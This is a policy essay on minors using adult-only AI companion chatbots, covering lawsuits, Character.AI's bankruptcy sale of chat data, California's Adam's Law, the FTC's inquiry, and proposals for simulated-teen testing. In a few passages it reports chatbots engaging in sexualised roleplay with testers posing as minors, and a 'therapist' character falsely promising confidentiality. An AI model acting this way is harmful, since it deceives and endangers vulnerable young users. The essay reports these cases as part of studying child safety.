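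The word "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument. OpenAI says it has safeguards to help people, "especially teens", when conversations become sensitive, so it expects some of its users to be suicidal teenagers. If such conversations counted as misuse, the users who most need those safeguards would have the weakest claim when the safeguards failed.

California law also makes the defence difficult. A manufacturer there can be liable for a design that injures someone who misused the product, unless the misuse was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The user's own fault can still reduce the damages, so OpenAI might lose on foreseeability but pay less because Adam broke the rules.

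The rule about parental permission gives OpenAI a somewhat better argument, because it put responsibility on a parent. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. Until then, even a parent who had given permission could do little within ChatGPT to supervise a teenager's use. Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss, as well as bringing the claims he could have brought had he lived. The terms may be a weaker defense against the claims for their own loss, because Adam was the one who accepted them.

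No court appears to have ruled on this defence in *Raine*. The May 2025 decision in *Garcia* does not settle it either, because Sewell was old enough to use Character.AI under its own rules. Advocate Magazine says courts in Florida and California have recognised chatbots as "products", which would help the families. It cites *Garcia* for Florida, but the California decision it cites was about social media.

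If the 16-year-old on Replika were harmed, the same dispute could follow. The company could say that she lied to get into an app she was not allowed to use, and that the 18+ rule was itself a warning. Her lawyers could cite the monitoring data showing that Replika was among the AI apps popular with American children. They could also demand the company's own records, and any account it had flagged as a minor's would show that it knew some teenagers got in. After several years of such evidence, no large chatbot company can easily claim that underage use is unforeseeable. Replika's better defence would be that it had taken reasonable steps to keep her out. A negligence case might then depend on the quality of the age check, and a company that relied on a typed birth date would have a weak defence.

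Companies may also have a defence under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Judges have used it to dismiss many suits against social media companies. Public Knowledge thinks the law does not apply to chatbots because they write their own replies, but the question is unsettled. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. The act would presume that a product's risks were not "open and obvious" to users under 18, making it harder for companies to argue that a teenager should have recognised them.

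### The cases as evidence

Court files can contain both sides of a long series of real conversations, along with the company's own records about them. Nearly every study of teenagers and chatbots lacks this material. In *Raine*, OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. According to OpenAI's December 2025 update, the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. If the court releases most of them, researchers could check whether ChatGPT's replies got worse over months, which the simulated tests were too short to show.

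A settlement can keep evidence from becoming public. Garcia's lawyers saw messages that Sewell had written in the minutes before his death, but when she testified in September 2025, she had not been allowed to read them because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. The case then settled without a trial, where such evidence might have come out.

It is also much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death than to show what it wrote. In *Raine*, OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began before the teenager used ChatGPT. Those thoughts would not clear OpenAI, since a chatbot could make an existing danger worse. Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Their account makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but teenagers often hide distress, and an investigation can miss it.

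The number of lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. More than a thousand Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a typical year. Pew found that 59% of that age group used ChatGPT. If the teenagers who died used it at the same rate, about 600 of them would have been users even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. A death after chatbot use therefore proves little unless the conversations show that the chatbot played a part. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who did and did not use the chatbot, and no lawsuit provides that comparison.

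Lawsuits also overrepresent certain companies. A family is more likely to sue if it can recover the conversations, the harm is severe and the defendant has money. OpenAI and Google are obvious targets. A lone developer running a sexual role-play site may have no assets worth pursuing, and the parents may never learn that their child used it. The shortage of cases about adult-only companions is therefore weak evidence that those products are safer.

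### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, which could include cases that never reached court. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, accepts submissions from the public. Its editors review them and group reports of the same event into one entry. They usually rely on news stories and other public documents, and do not examine the victim or obtain the company's logs. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts these incidents by type of risk.

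An entry on Character.AI shows why such records need careful reading. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes MIT's description of chatbots engaging in "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior toward users posing as minors". Users posing as minors are testers, so this entry resembles a simulated-teen test more than a report of harm to a child. The behaviour is still alarming, but it would be wrong to count the entry as a case of an injured child.

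The databases also overlap with the lawsuits. A death that leads to a complaint gets press coverage, and that coverage can lead to a database entry, so the entry and the lawsuit are not independent evidence. Less visible harm, such as a 15-year-old who stops seeing her friends, rarely makes the news. An entry also may not state the user's real age or the product's age rule, so off-label use is hard to identify. Researchers can use the databases to find events worth investigating, but not to determine how often minors come to harm on adult-only systems.

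### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the data of its minors

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, the conversations of millions of users became assets that it could sell to pay its debts. The platform holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The number of minors' accounts is close to the roughly two million teenage users that Pew's 2025 survey implied. This may be partly coincidence, since some people have several accounts and others stopped using theirs long ago. The count of minors' accounts also leaves out teenagers who registered as adults.

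The chats are unusually sensitive. Some are sexual, and in others users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm or eating disorders. The states cited in court a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if Character.AI flagged the user.

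The opening bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI named it in court. Dupré reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The attorneys general objected that the buyer could resell users' data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to delete their data.

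Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the buyer intends to keep the service running and maintain its privacy standards. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

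The promise to leave out under-18s' accounts and data addresses only part of the states' objection, because the sale includes the AI models. According to Jones, Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' conversations. A model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data, and even when it can't, the new owner would benefit from what minors wrote. In November the attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data.

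Character.AI may be able to trace the problem. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has thoroughly reviewed those records. The case also has a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise the judge on how the sale would affect users' privacy.

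Character.AI did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the minors' data that it still has. The company could delete it, or keep it for as long as the bankruptcy and any remaining lawsuits require. Deletion would best protect the teenagers, who never agreed to let strangers read these conversations. It would also destroy what may be the largest record of minors talking to companion chatbots. The published study of young users' Character.AI logs used data from only 11 people.

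Researchers could learn something from the chats without reading them. Before any chats are deleted, the court could have an independent expert publish totals that identify nobody, such as how many under-18s the company had flagged as at risk and how many users who had said they were adults were later found by the company to be minors.

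## Whether excluding minors discourages testing for them

An 18+ rule gives a company less reason to test how its chatbot treats teenagers. A California law will strengthen that effect from July 2027, because it requires child-safety assessments and audits only from companies that admit children. 18+ rules have done much less to stop outsiders from testing adult-only chatbots by posing as teenagers. They probably hinder studies of real minors most, since researchers can't properly give a 15-year-old a product whose terms forbid her to use it.

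The claim is that an 18+ rule makes it less likely that anyone will measure how safe a system is for the minors who use it anyway. The fair comparison is between a company with an 18+ rule and the same company if it admitted teenagers. Comparing Replika with ChatGPT would not settle the question, because OpenAI is much larger and attracts far more scrutiny. Even if the claim is true, exclusion could still be good policy, because a ban that kept out nearly every teenager might do more good than testing would.

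### Whether companies test for users they forbid

An adult-only company has no teen version to improve, so nobody there needs to know whether a teen-aware prompt works. A manager with a limited testing budget will also tend to spend it on the adults the company officially serves.

Yet AI companies often test for things they forbid. The big developers prohibit cyberattacks and weapons-making in their terms, but still spend heavily on testing whether their models would help with either. They do this because they expect some users to break the rules, and because governments and journalists want to see the results. Teenagers on adult-only chatbots may get less attention simply because fewer people outside the company have demanded results. Anthropic has another reason to test, since it lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

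Published safety reports are a poor guide to how much developers test their models' responses to minors. One reason is that "child safety" in these reports often refers to tests of whether a model will produce sexual material about children or help an adult groom a child. A model could refuse all such requests and still respond badly to a 15-year-old who says she hasn't eaten for two days.

The table gives one example from each of four developers.

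| Developer | Minimum age for its chatbot | Published example | What the developer examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | How the model treats users under 18 |
| Google | 13 | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | "Child safety", against the company's own thresholds for release |
| Meta | 13 | Llama 4, 2025 | Whether the model's output could put children at risk |
| Anthropic | 18 | Claude system cards, 2025 | Sexualisation of children, grooming and other abuse |

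OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model applies age-appropriate limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that OpenAI tested both models on how they apply those limits.

Four examples can't show whether age limits affect testing. Three of the four companies admit 13-year-olds, so if only one company had published a comparison like OpenAI's, there would be a 75% chance of it being one of those three even if age limits had no effect. Anthropic is the only adult-only developer in the table, so any practice unique to Anthropic would look like an effect of its age limit. The examples also come from different years, and companies may test more than they publish. Companion apps are even harder to compare because their makers rarely publish this kind of report.

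### Laws that reward not knowing

American law has also given companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. One example is the actual-knowledge standard in COPPA, the privacy law for under-13s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has declined to widen the standard. In a 2011 review, it explained that Congress had decided not to hold services liable for ages they should have worked out from users' browsing habits or friend networks, according to Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard*. Congress had feared that services would start guessing ages or blocking too many people.

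A company can't avoid COPPA by deliberately ignoring evidence that a user is under 13. The FTC treats "willful disregard" as a form of actual knowledge, following a Supreme Court opinion that people who blind themselves to direct proof of a fact in effect know it. If a user writes that she is 10 and a moderator reads the message, the company can't continue as before. It is less clear whether the company has actual knowledge when only the chatbot has processed the message. That matters because Figueira and colleagues found that chatbots kept talking to users they had just estimated to be under 13.

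COPPA has little direct bearing on a 16-year-old, even if the company knows her age. Companies' incentive not to learn that a user is a teenager comes mainly from newer state laws, such as California's Senate Bill 243. Its extra rules for minors, which covered AI disclosure, break reminders and sexual content, applied only to a user the operator "knows is a minor", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

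People injured by a violation could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. An operator that learned a user was 15 therefore took on three duties and some legal risk that it would have avoided by not finding out. Either way, it needed a protocol for suicidal users, because that part of the law covers users of all ages.

California's legislature tried to amend this wording in 2026 with Senate Bill 300. The official summary described a "constructive knowledge" standard, which would cover what an operator should have known, but the bill's text used "actual knowledge", as GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill partly for a constructive-knowledge standard that the text did not contain. The Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on 30 August.

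Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, makes it harder for app developers to claim they don't know a user's age. They must request an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A developer that receives one is deemed to know the user's age range even if it "willfully disregards the signal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). The FTC announced in February 2026 that it would not bring certain COPPA cases against companies that collect and use personal information only to establish age, provided they delete it promptly.

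The Senate versions of two federal bills, COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act, would go further and hold a company responsible when a user's age is "fairly implied". Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that this vague standard would push companies to collect more data about everyone, because they couldn't tell how much checking was enough. Colorado's privacy law addresses part of this concern by protecting a company from liability if it makes a commercially reasonable estimate of a user's age that turns out to be wrong. A company there therefore takes less legal risk by estimating ages than by not checking.

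These laws reward companies for not knowing which of their users are minors, but a company can still learn how its product treats teenagers by testing it with simulated ones. Such a test doesn't reveal any real user's age, so it would not trigger COPPA or the duties in SB 243. Lawsuits are a stronger reason to avoid testing. If a company's own tests showed that its companion encouraged a simulated 14-year-old to hide self-harm, a bereaved family's lawyers could demand the results and argue that the company had known of the danger. But a company that admits teenagers faces the same risk, and families can also argue that failing to test was negligent.

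### California's exemption for companies that exclude minors

California's SB 243 gave companion chatbot operators duties that applied only if they knew a user was a minor, so they could avoid those duties by not asking users' ages. In September 2026, the state replaced them with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which requires operators either to establish every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

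For web users without an age signal, operators must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations for that standard do not accept self-declared ages or an age limit, such as "18+", in the terms of service (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

However, an operator that checks ages and keeps minors out avoids nearly all the other requirements. The table follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

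| Duty under Adam's Law | Operator that admits minors | Operator that checks ages and excludes minors |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a description of its age checks | Yes | Yes |
| Assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | Yes | No |
| Commission independent child-safety audits | Yes | No |
| Let outsiders report child-safety incidents to it | Yes | No |
| Test its safety controls with samples of children and parents | Yes | No |
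| Keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it | Yes, for at least three years in serious cases | No |

Age checks miss some teenagers. If they worked almost perfectly, the exemption would make sense, because a company has little reason to assess risks to users it doesn't have. But if a 15-year-old's phone wrongly reports that she is an adult, the operator will presumably have met its duty to check, and nobody will have had to assess the risks its chatbot poses to her. Her family couldn't sue under Adam's Law either, because its right to sue covers only the duties of operators that admit children. They could still bring product-liability claims, as other families have, because the law leaves other remedies in place.

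The law could even reduce testing. A company that earns little from teenagers can now either pay for risk assessments and audits or pay only for age checks. Some companies that might have admitted teenagers and tested for them will probably exclude them instead.

Bernstein's plan for approval before launch also requires companies to test their products before admitting teenagers, so exclusion could in principle encourage testing. This incentive works only for a company that wants teenage customers enough to pay for the tests. The maker of an erotic companion has no plans to serve teenagers and would have no reason to test under either approach.

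Even for companies that admit children, the new duties are looser than the press summary quoted earlier suggested. Operators must assess risks before each release, not every year, and they need not publish the full assessment. They must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each kind of harm, describe their methods, and justify relying only on public benchmarks. The first audits are due by January 2029 and then every two years, with an extra one before any major change that raises the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032, which probably exempts most companion apps until then.

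The timetable also seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law removes the old duties towards known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July. In between, California companies may have fewer specific duties towards a user they know is 15 than they had in 2026.

### What outside researchers can still do

Outsiders who want to test how an adult-only chatbot responds to teenagers usually have to claim to be adults and then behave like minors, as Common Sense Media did with Claude. The chatbot's developer can close such accounts for breaking its terms, and a university's lawyers may advise researchers against opening them.

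Researchers face little risk of prosecution in the United States for breaking a site's terms. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington held that researchers who wanted to open fictitious accounts on job sites would not commit a computer crime just by breaking the sites' terms. The Justice Department took a similar position in its 2022 charging policy. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract or block them.

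Age limits have not prevented tests of Claude, Replika and other adult-only chatbots with simulated teenage users. The services that lack such tests, such as SpicyChat AI, tend to be sexual or little known. Those traits probably explain the lack of testing more than their age limits do.

Under the federal rules that most American universities follow, a study with real minors normally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. An ethics board can waive the parent's permission when it wouldn't protect the child, for example in research on neglected or abused children.

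Those rules apply whatever the chatbot's minimum age, but an 18+ limit makes them much harder to satisfy. Asking a mother's permission to study her son's use of Replika reveals to her that he uses it. Many teenagers would refuse to take part for that reason, and those who agreed would probably have unusually relaxed parents. A waiver might solve this for an anonymous survey. It would hardly justify a trial that gave Replika to 100 teenagers and withheld it from another 100, since the researchers would be arranging for minors to break the terms. This helps explain why nobody has run a trial of an adult-only companion with minors, although nobody seems to have run one with a companion that admits teenagers either.

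### What disappears when an account closes

When a company closes a minor's account on an adult-only service, it can no longer see what happens to that user. If it also deletes the data, it loses the record of what the chatbot told the user. A company that offers a teen version can move the user to it and continue to observe how they do.

If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, Adam's Law requires it to keep the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent where practicable. But this duty also applies only to operators that admit children. The operator of an adult-only service would have to keep the records only if another rule required it, such as the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

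Deletion protects teenagers' privacy, but companies could first record a few facts, such as how long the user had the account, whether the chatbot had shown a crisis line, and which signal revealed the user's age. None of this requires keeping the user's name or messages.

Defenders of exclusion can fairly reply that enforcing a ban also produces data. A company that looks for minors learns roughly how many it has caught and how they were using the product, which it wouldn't learn by ignoring underage use. But companies have kept that information to themselves, and Adam's Law won't make them publish it. Under the law, an operator that excludes minors has to publish only a "high-level description" of its age checks, which need not include how many minors it found.

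### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC demanded much of the missing information by ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on their companion chatbots. Its commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, using a power that lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each company to describe how it trained, tested and audited its product before release, and whether it did this differently for different age groups. Each company had to list the harms it looked for, the thresholds it set for release, and the job titles and credentials of the people who did the work. It also had to list every protective measure it considered, including any tailored to an age group, and explain why it rejected the ones it didn't adopt. The order included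 similar questions about monitoring after release.

The companies also had to report monthly users and minutes of use, including the 95th percentile, which would show how much the heaviest users talk to these chatbots. The order's age groups include under-13s, teenagers aged 13 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 24, according to PPC Land. An official of each company had to swear to the answers, which were due within 45 days.

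More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any results. It usually reports on such studies, but that can take years, as Claims Journal noted when the inquiry began. The report will aggregate or anonymize confidential commercial information, so it may not show which company tested what.

The FTC left the leading adult-only services out of its inquiry into how companies test for minors, the most searching official inquiry on the subject. All seven companies that it questioned offered chatbots open to at least some teenagers at the time. The list did not include Anthropic or the maker of Replika, one of the best-known companions. The FTC may simply have chosen large companies, and Claude is not sold as a companion. The inquiry's figures by age will also miss many unrecognised teenagers, because a company that believes a 16-year-old is 19 will presumably report her as a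 young adult.

### When a ban matters more than the tests

Keeping most teenagers off a chatbot might protect them better than testing it would. A rough comparison is possible using SAFE-Teen's average failure rates, which were 43.3% without a teen-aware prompt and 24.9% with one.

Suppose an age check recognises a share *s* of the teenagers on a service. Under a teen-version policy, the recognised teenagers get the prompt. Under a ban, the service turns them away, and a share *m* of them move to another chatbot with a failure rate of *w* per cent. The failures per 100 criteria, averaged over all the teenagers who started on the service, are:

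- with a teen version: 24.9*s* + 43.3(1 − *s*)
- with a ban: *mws* + 43.3(1 − *s*)

The unrecognised teenagers get the same chatbot either way, so the last term cancels. The ban leads to fewer failures if *mw* is less than 24.9. If the other chatbots fail 60% of the criteria, that happens when fewer than about 41% of the excluded teenagers move to one of them.

Admitting teenagers might also lead the company to test for them and use the results to improve the adult mode by *d* points. Unrecognised teenagers would then benefit too, and the ban would do better only if *mw* were less than 24.9 − *d*(1 − *s*)/*s*. With a 10-point improvement and an age check that recognises 80% of teenagers, the limit on the share who move falls from 41% to 37%. If the check recognises 30%, the limit falls to under 3%.

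Lost testing therefore matters little where age checks work well, but a great deal where most minors get through. The 60%, the 10 points and the recognition rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all teenagers use chatbots equally often. It also counts failures on deliberately difficult scenarios rather than actual harm, and ignores any support that excluded teenagers lose. Nobody has measured the share of teenagers who move elsewhere, which is the most important number for choosing between the policies.

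### How medicine dealt with the same problem

Children's medicine shows what can happen when a product is approved only for adults. From 1962, American drug companies had to prove that a new medicine worked before selling it. Many ran their trials only in adults, because children were a small market and trials with them were difficult and ethically awkward. The labels then carried a warning that nobody had established the drug's safety or effectiveness in children. By 1963 the paediatrician Harry Shirkey was calling children "therapeutic orphans".

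Doctors still had sick children to treat, so they prescribed the adult drugs and estimated the doses. In 2004, nearly four in five patients at a group of large American children's hospitals received at least one drug off-label. Estimating could be dangerous because children's bodies don't always handle a drug as a small adult's would. In the 1950s, some newborns died after receiving chloramphenicol, an antibiotic their livers could not yet break down properly.

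For decades the warnings on labels neither stopped the prescribing nor produced the missing trials. Congress then changed the incentives in two ways:

- The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 renewed a reward that Congress had first offered in 1997. A company that carries out the paediatric studies the FDA requests gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The extra months cover adult sales too, and the company earns them even if the drug turns out not to work in children.
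- The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require paediatric studies of many new drugs and new uses. It replaced an FDA rule that a federal court had struck down the year before. The requirement can apply even when the company wants to sell the drug only to adults, though the FDA can waive it, for example when children don't get the disease.

The FDA has since counted more than 1,000 label changes that added information about children. The share of medicines without such information on the label has fallen from roughly 80% to about half. Some of the studies contradicted what doctors had assumed. For example, children under five needed higher doses for their weight of the epilepsy drug gabapentin than older patients did.

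Doing a study under either law does not give a company permission to sell the drug for children. If a trial shows that a medicine is useless or harmful in 10-year-olds, the label will include that finding, and doctors can stop prescribing the medicine to them. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, a company has to do the study only if it seeks permission to serve children.

The parallel with chatbots is weak in several places. The FDA could demand studies because no company can sell a new drug without its approval, and no agency approves chatbots. The six extra months also have no obvious equivalent, since chatbot companies don't depend on a patent that keeps copies off the market. A company may change its model several times a year, so a test soon goes out of date, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same for decades. And a child in a drug trial may benefit from the treatment, which is harder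 to say of a teenager assigned to a romantic chatbot.

Researchers can learn something useful about how a chatbot responds to teenagers by simulating a teenager's messages, without involving a child. Drug trials are harder to replace because nobody can simulate a child's liver well enough. A law could require simulated tests of adult-only chatbots at fairly low cost and with no risk to minors.

### Requiring tests without admitting minors

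The most direct remedy would be to extend the risk assessment in Adam's Law to adult-only companions. The operator would keep its 18+ rule, test its adult mode with simulated teens before each major release, and publish the results. To limit the burden, the duty could apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users, or only to those whose own checks had found a certain number of minors. The second trigger would again reward companies for not looking for minors.

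Companies would object to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce already called Adam's Law "overly prescriptive and burdensome", and the American Innovators Network argued that it would cost startups disproportionately, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*. The argument about startups is somewhat convincing for full audits, which need outside experts, but less so for automated tests, which a small company could run with a public benchmark and a language model.

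A more serious objection is that a family's lawyers could use the published results against the company. A legislature could pass a law under which running the tests would not count as evidence that the company wanted underage users. The law should not protect a company that finds a danger and does not fix it, or the tests would protect companies more than teenagers.

Outside researchers need protection too. Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test its product in good faith and follow agreed rules on privacy and disclosure. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws, and in 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed extending such promises to tests of AI models. For tests of underage use, the promise would have to cover accounts with false ages. Researchers should not have to register each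 account in advance, because a company that knew which accounts were tests could treat them more carefully than real users' accounts. They could give the company a list afterwards so that it could remove those accounts from its statistics.

A safe harbour would do little for research with real minors, which depends on data only the companies hold. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but many companion apps are too small to qualify. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, but the enacted law does not. Full audit reports go to the attorney general only on request and stay confidential, while the public gets a high-level summary.

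Legislators could start by having every companion service, whatever its minimum age, report a few figures each year that don't identify any user. These would include how many self-declared adults the service later found to be minors, how long those minors had used it before it found them, and how many of them had mentioned suicide or self-harm.
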